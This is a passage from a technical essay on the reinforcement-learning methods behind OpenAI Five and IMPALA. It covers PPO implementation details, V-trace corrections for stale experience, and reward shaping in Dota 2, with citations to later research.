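| PPO without refinements | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with refinements | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without refinements | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with refinements, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The refinements raised PPO's scores by 17% to 20%. On the Humanoid task, they raised the score of TRPO, the older method, by 76%, and TRPO then beat PPO. On each task, the largest effect of adding refinements was about two to four times the largest effect of switching between PPO and TRPO.

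PPO without clipping came close to the full method on two tasks, which seems to contradict the original result of −0.39. A likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings for the unclipped version. The best policy learning rates they found for it were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than standard PPO's, and small steps, like clipping, keep the policy from changing too much. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce its limit of 1.2. The largest probability ratios they measured on Humanoid repeatedly exceeded it, because clipping removes an action's own gradient but can't stop updates for other actions from changing its probability.

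Google researchers Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied the same question on a larger scale in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks. They varied related choices together at random, then estimated how well each option performs when the related choices are modestly tuned.

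PPO's objective performed best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. It clearly beat the plain policy gradient and V-trace, neither of which limits how far the policy moves. V-trace was at a disadvantage because it was designed for data that are only slightly out of date. Together with the results for TRPO, this suggests that having some limit on policy changes matters more than PPO's particular way of imposing it. Researchers are still looking for alternatives, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one.

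Starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer also improved the Humanoid score by 66%, although papers rarely mention this setting. Normalising the observations was crucial on four of the five tasks, while normalising the value function was crucial on two and harmful on another. Clipping the value function's loss, a refinement in OpenAI's code, made results worse.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, published in 2022 on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the fullest inventory. It lists 13 core details, nine for Atari, nine for robotics, five for networks with an LSTM and one for actions with several components. According to anecdotal accounts in the post, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where one of the Atari details had come from. On Breakout, OpenAI's own code scored 274.8 in its July 2017 version, 114.3 in an October 2018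 revision and 409.3 in its last version, from January 2020. These figures come from separate benchmark runs, so they don't show which changes caused the differences.

"PPO" is therefore better understood as a family of programs that share an objective. A team with only the paper might have got much worse results, which weakens the claim that OpenAI only had to scale up a published formula. But nearly all of these details are general techniques, and many were in public code before OpenAI Five began training, so they don't weaken the broader claim that existing methods were enough.

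It isn't clear which details mattered in Dota 2. Most of this evidence comes from small networks, typically with two layers of 64 units, and some findings reversed at OpenAI's scale. Andrychowicz and colleagues found several passes over the data crucial, while OpenAI did best with about one. They also found little benefit from an entropy bonus on most tasks, but it helped in Dota 2. OpenAI set many details "without full ablations", so we can't tell from its paper which ones mattered.

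### Other games

A standard method should also work on problems it wasn't designed for. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested PPO on four sets of cooperative tasks, including StarCraft battles, simulated football and the card game Hanabi. With little tuning and no task-specific changes, PPO often matched or beat competing methods that reuse old experience, in both final results and the amount of experience needed. These tasks require teamwork, as Dota 2 does, but they don't include a contest between two learning teams.

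Self-play is harder in competitive games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent plays too much rock, its copy learns to play paper, the agent then learns to play scissors, and the two can keep cycling without improving. Researchers therefore developed specialised methods with better theoretical guarantees. Some train against a mixture of past policies, an approach OpenAI borrowed from loosely when it used past opponents. Others adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, the leading exact method for solving games such as small versions of poker.

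Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether these specialised methods were better than PPO in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They used five games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, meaning the average amount a perfect opponent could win against the agent. One was a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven methods on each game, then retrained the best five with new random seeds, for about 7,000 runs in all.

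PPO and two other general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. Two of the four specialised methods occasionally matched them, and the other two were mostly far behind. The general methods used a stronger entropy bonus than is usual in single-agent tasks. Earlier researchers may have missed such settings and wrongly concluded that PPO doesn't work in these games.

This is strong support for PPO as a general method, though Rudolph and colleagues don't consider their hypothesis proven. Four of the five games are similar to each other, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and they tested one version of each specialised approach out of dozens. The games are also tiny compared with Dota 2. OpenAI never measured how exploitable its agent was, but 29 public teams beat it, so it had weaknesses.

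Work from 2026 has improved on the standard method. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* introduces VRPO and compares it with versions of PPO and related methods under the same training schedule. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower in every medium-sized game tested, for about 5% more computation, so GAE, which OpenAI Five also used, is not the best choice for every game with hidden information. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* keeps PPO as its base but pulls the policy towards either random play or an average of its recent versions, and changes the starting positions to help it explore.

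### Driving

Driving is a harder test of generality than zero-sum games. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play came from such games, while drivers share an interest in avoiding crashes. It used PPO to train a single policy that controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene. The vehicles began by moving at random and crashing often.

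The best-known result is Gigaflow, a 2025 project by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple. *SHRED* (2026) reports that Gigaflow trained one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists through massively parallel self-play, without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, but a simulated kilometre is not equivalent to a real one.

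*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open-source software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its agents did not reach Gigaflow's performance. Getting self-play to work at scale evidently still takes more than knowing the general method.

Self-play also leaves the agent's behaviour towards people largely untested. In Dota 2, an unusual style is an advantage if it wins. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that on a road, a policy that only maximises its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. It therefore adds a reward for behaving like a model trained on human driving. PPO can optimise such a reward, but plain self-play doesn't supply it.

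Another obstacle is the amount of experience needed, which *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts at billions of steps for human-level performance or better. That paper uses an imitation method instead of reinforcement learning to train large networks that drive from images. *Pictura* (2026), which came out a month later, uses PPO with images rendered from each driver's point of view. To make this practical, it relies on a purpose-built simulator, heavy randomisation and carefully shaped rewards.

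## Correcting for out-of-date experience in IMPALA and OpenAI Five

PPO works best when the policy it updates is almost the same as the policy that generated the data. A program on one machine can ensure this by playing for a while, stopping to update the network, and then playing with the new version. IMPALA and OpenAI Five used far more machines, and alternating like this would have left many of them idle. Both teams therefore ran playing and learning at the same time, so the network learned from slightly out-of-date experience. DeepMind dealt with this by changing the update rule, and OpenAI by moving data through its system faster.

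### How experience goes out of date

In IMPALA, each actor copies the latest network from the learner, plays 100 steps of a 3D task and sends the results to a queue. The learner meanwhile keeps updating the network with experience from other actors. By the time the learner reaches this actor's data, its policy may be several updates ahead of the policy that chose the actions.

Suppose the old policy turned left at a junction half the time, but the current one turns left only 10% of the time. Half of the recorded attempts go left. If the learner treats the recorded attempts as if the current policy had produced them, it learns how valuable the junction was for the old policy, and it gives left turns five times as much weight in the policy update as they should have.

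The alternative is to make the processes wait for each other. Espeholt and colleagues measured how much this slows processing on a single machine with 48 CPUs, using a task whose episodes vary in length and restart slowly. A synchronous actor-critic method that waited for every copy of the task after each step processed 5,000 frames a second. When it waited only at the end of each stretch of play, it processed 17,500. IMPALA, which did not wait, processed 20,500. IMPALA outperformed the synchronous method on only two of five tasks trained separately, so its advantage was more in speed than in quality of learning.

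### The V-trace target

Each actor records the probability it gave to every action. The learner divides its current probability for that action by the recorded one, which gives the same probability ratio that PPO clips. V-trace uses this ratio to adjust both the value estimates and the policy update.

For the situation x at step s, the value function learns to predict this target:

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) · (c_s · c_(s+1) · … · c_(t−1)) · ρ_t · δ_t

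The sum runs over the recorded steps t, starting at s. As in the advantage estimates of PPO, δ_t is the one-step surprise, r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t). The two kinds of weight are both truncated versions of the probability ratio:

- ρ_t = min(ρ̄, ratio at step t)
- c_t = min(c̄, ratio at step t)

The designer chooses the limits ρ̄ and c̄, with ρ̄ at least as large as c̄. The weight ρ adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take the action that led to the surprise. The product of the c's adjusts for how likely it is to take the earlier actions that led to that point. If the two policies are identical and the limits are at least 1, every weight is 1, and the target is the sum of the discounted rewards and the estimated value of the last situation.

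In a two-step example with no discount, value estimates of zero and both limits set to 1, the second step gives a reward of 1. The first action's probability has fallen from 50% to 10%, a ratio of 0.2, and the second action's has risen from 10% to 50%, a ratio of 5.

| | Ratio | Product of earlier c's | ρ | Surprise | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

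The V-trace target is 0.2, compared with 1 without correction. V-trace lowers the target because the current policy rarely takes the first action, so a reward that followed this action is weaker evidence of how much reward that policy can expect.

Without truncation, however, the target would be 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as with no correction. The old and current policies are equally likely to play this pair of actions, since 50% × 10% and 10% × 50% are both 5%. With truncation, the target reflects the fall in the first probability but not the rise in the second. V-trace uses truncation despite such errors because it makes the targets vary less.

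The policy update multiplies the usual push on each action by

ρ_s · (r_s + γv_(s+1) − V(x_s))

In the example, the part in brackets is 1 for both actions, so the first gets a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1 instead of 5. The second action would contribute nothing to PPO's update, because its probability has already risen far past the clipping limit.

### What the two limits control

The limit ρ̄ determines which policy's values the learner ends up with. Suppose that at the second step above there is only one other action, and it earns nothing. The situation is worth 0.1 under the old policy and 0.5 under the current one. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace settles on the value of a policy somewhere between them, which picks each action a with a probability proportional to

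min(ρ̄ · old probability of a, current probability of a)

For the rewarded action this is min(0.1, 0.5) = 0.1, and for the other it is min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5. The in-between policy picks the rewarded action 0.1/0.6 of the time, so the estimate settles at about 0.17. Raising ρ̄ to 2 gives 0.29, and a limit of 5 or more gives the correct 0.5. The error is large here because the two policies are very different. When an actor is only a few updates behind, most ratios should be close to 1 and the error should be small.

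The limit c̄ affects how fast the estimates converge. The c's are multiplied together, so without a limit their product can become very large. If every ratio in a 100-step stretch were 1.1, the product would reach about 13,800, and one late surprise would outweigh everything else in the target. A limit of 1 keeps the product from growing, but it also makes distant events count for less. If the c's average about 0.95, a surprise 50 steps away keeps only about 8% of its weight, and its effect takes more updates to reach earlier situations.

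Espeholt and colleagues proved that c̄ has no effect on the final values. The proof covers programs that store a separate value for every situation, as a program can for tic-tac-toe, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. In their experiments they set both limits to 1. They also tried 10 and 100 for ρ̄, but 1 worked best, so reducing the noise was worth the extra bias.

### Retrace and GA3C

V-trace is a close relative of Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced two years earlier. Rémi Munos worked on both. Retrace was meant to combine the strengths of three older corrections:

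- Importance sampling multiplies the full ratios. It is right on average, but its variance can be enormous or even infinite.
- Q(λ) ignores the ratios and uses a constant weight. It has low variance but is only guaranteed to work if the two policies are similar.
- Tree backup multiplies the current policy's probabilities. It is safe with any data but wastes information when the policies are similar. If both policies choose an action half the time, tree backup halves the weight of everything that follows, although nothing needs correcting.

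Retrace multiplies importance sampling ratios truncated at 1. This keeps the variance low, works with data from any policy and discards little information when the policy that generated the data is close to the one being trained.

Retrace estimates a separate value for each action in each situation. Because the first action is given, only the later ones need correcting, and Retrace converges to the exact values of the current policy. Actor-critic methods such as IMPALA usually learn one value per situation, which averages over the actions. V-trace therefore has to correct for the first action too, which it does with ρ. Truncating ρ causes the bias in the example above.

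So V-trace was new, but not a large step from earlier work. Truncated ratios were older still, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to 2008.

GA3C, the system most similar to IMPALA, had used a much simpler fix. Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016). It moved the A3C method onto a graphics processor and generated and used data up to 45 times faster with large networks. Like IMPALA, it had a queue between playing and learning. Its training could become unstable, partly because the policy update divides by the action's current probability. If that probability has fallen to one in a billion since the actor chose the action, the update becomes extremely large.

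Babaeizadeh and colleagues added a small constant to the probability before dividing by it. With a constant of one in a million, the division can multiply the update by at most a million. This prevents the most extreme updates but doesn't correct ordinary errors. For example, the left turn whose probability fell from 50% to 10% still gets five times too much weight.

### The test on five tasks

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with three alternatives on five DeepMind Lab tasks, training a separate agent for each. The first alternative had no correction, and the second added the small constant used in GA3C. The third, called "one-step", multiplied each action's policy update by its truncated ratio, as V-trace does, but left the value targets uncorrected.

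They also repeated the test with much older data, drawing half of each training batch from a store of the last 10,000 stretches of play. This technique is called experience replay. The table shows average final scores.

| Task | Replay | V-trace | One-step | Small constant | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | No | 46.8 | 51.8 | 44.2 | 40.3 |
| Water maze | Yes | 47.1 | 54.7 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
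| Keys and doors | No | 32.9 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| Keys and doors | Yes | 35.8 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | No | 31.3 | 25.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Laser tag | Yes | 34.5 | 26.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Exploration | No | 229.2 | 215.8 | 107.7 | 94.9 |
| Exploration | Yes | 250.8 | 204.8 | 101.5 | 85.0 |
| Fruit collection | No | 43.8 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 16.1 |
| Fruit collection | Yes | 46.9 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 11.2 |

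Without replay, the uncorrected agent barely learned laser tag, scoring 5.0 against 31.3 for V-trace, and it scored 94.9 against 229.2 in exploration. Even the ordinary lag of IMPALA's system was therefore enough to severely impair learning on some tasks. GA3C's constant recovered nearly all of the loss in fruit collection, which suggests that exploding updates were the main problem there, but it did not help in laser tag.

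The one-step correction came close to V-trace and beat it on two tasks, water maze and keys and doors. Most of the benefit at normal lag therefore came from reweighting the policy update, which is a basic use of importance sampling. V-trace's correction of the value targets became more useful when replay added older data. V-trace then scored highest on four of the five tasks, and it was the only method that replay improved on all five.

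These scores average the best three of 24 combinations of settings, and the table gives no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. The large differences show that IMPALA needed some correction, but not necessarily a new one, because without replay, the one-step version might have worked almost as well.

### IMPALA against A3C

IMPALA outscored A3C on DMLab-30 (46.5% against 23.8% with the same deep network), but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of V-trace, because the two systems also organise training differently.

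*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel. Each worker plays, computes a gradient from its own experience and sends it to a shared set of parameters. In the original version, a worker did this after every five actions. A3C has a lag of its own, because other workers may change the shared parameters before a gradient arrives. IMPALA's actors send experience instead of gradients, and a central learner computes each update from thousands of steps at once.

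IMPALA was also much faster, taking about 10 hours to reach the performance that A3C approached after 7.5 days. Speed doesn't explain the whole gap, since Espeholt and colleagues found that IMPALA also learned more from the same amount of experience. This advantage could come from the larger updates, the correction or both. The published comparison can't separate them because it doesn't include a run of IMPALA without V-trace on all thirty tasks.

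### How OpenAI Five kept its data fresh

The lag was potentially much worse in Dota 2. OpenAI ran the games at about half speed, because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many, and a game could take two hours. Early in the project, the machines sent their data only after a game had ended. By the time the network learned from the data, it could be several hours old and thousands of gradient steps out of date. Berner and colleagues report that the resulting updates were often useless or destructive.

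OpenAI changed the system so that the machines sent data after every 256 decisions, which is 34 seconds of game time or about a minute of real time. The processors that chose the moves also fetched new parameters about once a minute. Cutting games into short pieces did little harm, because the advantage estimates depend mostly on the next few dozen decisions.

The new design aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1, meaning that the network being trained was at most about one version ahead of the one that had played. OpenAI tested how much staleness mattered by holding data back in a queue. A staleness of about 8 versions slowed training markedly, even though the delay was only a few minutes in a project lasting months.

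Each version in OpenAI's system covers 32 gradient steps, so 8 versions are about 256 steps. IMPALA's lag is usually counted in single updates. OpenAI's "fresh" data could therefore be dozens of updates old, though updates in two systems this different aren't equivalent either.

Reusing data also hurt training. Training on each piece of data two or three times on average could double the time needed to learn. In the most extreme run, which used each piece about 6.3 times on average, the agent seemed to level off below a TrueSkill rating of 75, compared with about 105 for the simple scripted program. The best run used each piece only about 0.57 times on average, which required twice as many machines to run the games.

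In this experiment, OpenAI increased reuse by running fewer games at once. This also made the data less varied, which may have caused some of the slowdown. Like the staleness test, the experiment covered only early training.

OpenAI also compared its system with a synchronous version that had a staleness of zero and used no data more than once. The two improved at a similar rate per update, so the slightly old data did little visible harm. But the asynchronous system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times sooner in real time because it didn't have to wait for fresh data. A rating of 150 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG, so the trade-off might have been different later in training.

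### Two solutions to the same problem

OpenAI Five did have some mathematical correction, because PPO's clipped probability ratio works much like the one-step method in DeepMind's test. The advantage estimates contain no ratios, so they still depend on what the older policy did next. Training slowed when the data was 8 versions old, which shows that PPO's correction was not enough for data of that age.

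*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backward lag, which exists before an update begins, from forward lag, which builds up as the learner takes several steps on the same data. PPO's clipping mainly addresses forward lag. V-trace addresses backward lag, and OpenAI reduced that lag by sending data sooner.

It isn't clear which solution was better. OpenAI did not report testing V-trace in Dota 2, though Berner and colleagues suggested that methods more tolerant of old data might significantly improve a system like theirs. V-trace let IMPALA benefit from replayed experience, whereas OpenAI had to keep producing new games but could use an existing update rule.

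Training at scale left both projects with out-of-date experience, a problem that more machines alone could not solve. More machines would have produced more data for OpenAI's early system, but the data would still have been hours old. DeepMind solved the problem with mathematics and OpenAI with systems engineering. OpenAI's solution is consistent with the claim that existing algorithms were enough, but not with the claim that OpenAI added only compute.

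### Truncated ratios in language-model training

The same problem now arises in reinforcement learning for large language models. Some processors generate answers while others update the model, and waiting for the longest answers wastes time. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, found that synchronous PPO took about 1.7 times as long per training step as asynchronous PPO.

Engineers still limit the lag directly. *DORA* (2026) describes a system with an adjustable maximum lag, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) presents a method for rejecting old answers before training. Many systems also use probability ratios for each token (a word or part of a word). *LlamaRL* (2025) does this in large-scale training, and two methods called CISPO and SAO limit the ratios. One reason to limit them is that a few answers with huge ratios can dominate an update, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues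 observed in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026). Their remedy also lowers the learning rate when this happens, and training stayed stable with data 128 steps old.

V-trace itself is no longer the strongest option. Hu and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems and on questions that require searching for information.

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-trace | 45.4% | 37.8% |
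| COPC without corrected advantages | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

COPC ignores tokens whose ratios are too far from 1 when it updates the policy. In its advantage estimates, it weights each surprise by that step's own clipped ratio, without V-trace's product of earlier ratios. Leaving out that product may explain part of COPC's lead, because over thousands of tokens a product of weights that can't exceed 1 may shrink almost to zero, and the reward at the end of an answer would then hardly affect the first tokens. COPC's final accuracy on one mathematics test was similar whether the data were 8 or 64 steps old.

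Other methods also still use V-trace's target as a component. Honari and colleagues compute it once before each round of updates, whereas IMPALA computes it repeatedly. In tests on simulated robots, greater lag hurt every method they compared, including PPO and IMPALA, but it hurt theirs less.

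## Reward shaping in OpenAI Five

An update rule such as PPO makes an agent better at collecting whatever rewards its designers choose. The obvious reward in Dota 2 is the result of the game, but OpenAI also rewarded about twenty other things, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. This practice is called reward shaping, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list examples from the early 1990s, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard. The method was therefore standard, but the team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to choose the rewards.

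### The credit-assignment problem

Each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so a team makes about 100,000. A single result per game isn't enough to tell which of them helped, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. A value function makes this easier, but it first has to learn which situations lead to wins, and it has only that one result per game to learn from.

Discounting makes the problem worse. With the 180-second horizon OpenAI used in its small experiments, a win 45 minutes away counts for e^−15, or about 0.3 millionths, of an immediate one, so the opening moves would get almost no signal from the result. A longer horizon restores the signal but adds noise.

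Intermediate rewards shorten the delay between an action and its reward. The agent gets a reward as soon as its hero earns gold, so it can learn to collect gold long before it learns how gold helps it win.

### The reward table

OpenAI wrote the reward function at the start of the project, relying on team members' familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes. According to Berner and colleagues, it rewards things that human players generally agree are good. The table has 21 entries, including these:

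| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
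| Spending one second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards in the table. The total reward for a kill is still positive. The designers made a similar correction for landing the final blow on a creep, one of the small computer-controlled units that supply gold.

Some entries reflect more detailed judgements about the game. A hero close to death is in much more danger, so the reward for health follows a curve. Losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44. OpenAI chose the curve once and never tuned it.

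### Three adjustments

OpenAI adjusted these rewards in three ways before training on them.

The first adjustment accounts for time. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so they earn far more gold and experience towards the end, and training would otherwise concentrate on the late game. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(minutes played / 10)

A barracks is nominally worth more than the win, but this scaling makes it worth less after about four minutes. At minute 30, a barracks is worth 1.3 and the win is still worth 5.

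The second adjustment, "team spirit", shares rewards among teammates. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the average over the five heroes on the team is mean(ρ), the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ · mean(ρ)

Each hero keeps its own rewards when τ = 0, and all five receive the same amount when τ = 1. OpenAI Five began with τ = 0.3 and ended with τ = 1.

The third adjustment subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams' rewards add up to zero. Without this step, both teams could earn high rewards by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

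For example, suppose a hero gains 100 gold at minute 20 and nobody else earns anything. The gold is worth 100 × 0.006 = 0.6, which the time adjustment reduces to 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216. The team average is 0.216/5, or about 0.043. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 0.216 + 0.3 × 0.043, or about 0.164, and each teammate receives about 0.013. Each of the five opponents then loses 0.043. The hero's team loses nothing because the opponents earned nothing.

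### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong thing. In a well-known 1998 case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to collect it repeatedly by riding in a loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each situation. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then

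F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the cyclist's potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 1. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 metres earns 10, and riding back costs 10, so a loop earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over a whole game. Each situation's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

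γ^T Φ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every game, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(first situation). The agent's choices can't affect that number, so the extra rewards change every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from simple rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

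OpenAI modelled its rewards loosely on this method, but Berner and colleagues state that its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't explain why, but their description of the rewards suggests several reasons:

- A hero keeps the reward for gold even if it later loses the gold, so gains and losses don't cancel.
- Health comes closer to a true potential, but the time adjustment prevents exact cancellation. A hero that loses the first half of its health at minute 10 pays 0.34, and gets back only 0.20 if it recovers at minute 20.
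- Nothing takes the accumulated rewards back at the end of the game. Two policies that win equally often can therefore earn different totals.

The 1999 proof also covers only a single agent, as Lu and colleagues point out, whereas Dota 2 has two competing teams.

### When the reward and the goal differ

OpenAI found evidence of such a mismatch by accident. Early in the project, the team varied τ at random from game to game and gave the network 128 learned numbers indicating its value. The team soon stopped randomizing τ, but removing inputs from a trained network was difficult, so it left the numbers in. Much later, someone debugging a failed change to the network replaced all 128 with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one.

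Berner and colleagues believe that training had not found this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. This is plausible because winning gives each hero 5 and losing gives −5, so a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% adds only 0.5 to the expected reward, ignoring discounting. A lead of about 230 gold per hero at minute 20 adds the same amount. If the altered agent collected slightly less gold, that could have offset the reward from its extra wins. This is a single case, and the effect was small. The team also never learned why zero was a good value when changing the numbers in other random directions always made the agent worse.

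IMPALA's designers changed rewards too, though they didn't add rewards for new events. When Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on single 3D tasks, they clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. For the thirty tasks of DMLab-30, they used a formula they call "optimistic asymmetric clipping":

0.3 · min(tanh(r), 0) + 5 · max(tanh(r), 0)

The function tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. The full formula turns a reward of 1 into 3.8, a reward of 10 into 5, and a penalty of −10 into only −0.3. This keeps tasks with large scores from dominating the training of the shared network, and it makes penalties matter much less than gains. The formula contains no knowledge of any particular task, but it can change which behaviour is best. An agent that gives up 10 points to gain 1 loses 9 points on the task but gets a training reward of about +3.5.

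### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI tested the value of shaping by training a small-scale agent with rewards only for winning and losing. The agent surprised the team by reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the roughly 100 of OpenAI's scripted program. But it needed much more experience than an agent trained with the full reward table. It also played the opening worse, although it had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

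Besides removing the shaped rewards, the experiment lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. A longer horizon was necessary because, with the shorter one, the result of a game would have had little effect on what the agent learned from all but the last few minutes. But a long horizon can itself slow learning, and Berner and colleagues don't report a run that combined it with the shaped rewards. We therefore can't tell how much of the slowdown came from removing the rewards.

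The rating of 155 is also about 100 points below that of the version that beat the world champions, which was rated 254. So the experiment shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 fairly well without shaping, but not that it could reach champion level.

OpenAI also tested two parts of the reward function separately. In the team-spirit experiment, τ = 0 worked best at the start, up to a rating of about 125, but τ = 0.5 was ahead by ratings of 150 to 175. Sharing rewards probably hurt while the heroes were still learning to fight because it adds noise. A hero that makes a good move may be penalised because a teammate died at the same moment. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later in training, since the team wins or loses together, but this experiment covered only the early stage.

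The other test concerned lanes, the three paths that connect the bases. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources of the other two. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. Seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward more than dying did. Yet an agent trained without lane assignments did almost as well. Experts can evidently be wrong about which rewards an agent needs. OpenAI didn't test most of the other entries in the reward table individually, so a much shorter table might have worked too.

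### Sparse rewards in other games

AlphaGo Zero learned only from the final result of each game. *DISCOVER* (2025) identifies self-play as a central reason for success in games like Go. Even a beginner wins about half of its games against a copy of itself, so it has both wins and losses to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero had a much easier credit-assignment problem than OpenAI Five, so its success without reward shaping doesn't show that OpenAI could have omitted it. AlphaGo Zero's games were far shorter, and because tree search supplied a target for every move, only the value function had to learn directly from the results.

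Even then, results can be misleading. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero's games with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for exact analysis. In some positions, the player to move would have lost against perfect play but won because the opponent made a mistake. The network then learns from the result that a losing position is good. AlphaZero played both games strongly but not perfectly, and its decisive errors came early, when it had to preserve an advantage over many moves. These findings may not carry over to larger games.

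The real-time strategy game Generals.io is a closer parallel to Dota 2. Each player expands an army across a grid, sees only the nearby squares and tries to capture the enemy's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained with PPO and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was strong enough to rank first in all ten weekly standings during two months of public play. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

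An earlier agent for the same game, by two of the same researchers, used potential-based shaping. It won 71.9% of its games against a version without shaping, which had learned an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit. In the 2026 project, Straka and colleagues repeated the comparison with four runs with shaping and four without. After 24 hours of training, the agents with shaping led by an average of 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best agent without shaping was rated above two of the four with it. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience as the agents in this comparison, and Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training.

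But the agent still needed its designers' help to get started. With the bases at their normal distance, a random player almost never captures the enemy's base, so it wins too rarely to learn. Straka and colleagues began with the bases only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages to between 17 and 28. This method relied on the designers' knowledge of how to make the game easier instead of their knowledge of which events are good. OpenAI used a similar aid for Roshan, a powerful monster that heroes can kill for a valuable prize. It gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game so that weak agents could sometimes kill it.

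Badly chosen intermediate rewards can be worse than none. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of positions from eight strategy games. In 8% to 68% of the pairs, depending on the game, the position with the higher in-game score led to the worse outcome. In Freeciv, an empire-building game, this happened in 26% of pairs overall but in 55% of those from the first tenth of the game, when investments in growth have not yet produced results.

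Liu and colleagues then trained a language model to play Freeciv with different rewards. When training games began with 80 turns left, rewarding only the final score worked better than rewarding the in-game score throughout, but a learned reward worked best. To create it, they trained a second model to judge which of two positions would lead to a higher final score, using saved games that they had replayed to the end. They turned its judgements into a potential and rewarded the player for increasing it. This improved the player's final score by 77% more than rewarding only the final score did. In full games of 120 turns, using one of the simpler rewards early on and gradually switching to the learned one worked best.

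### Convenience or human knowledge

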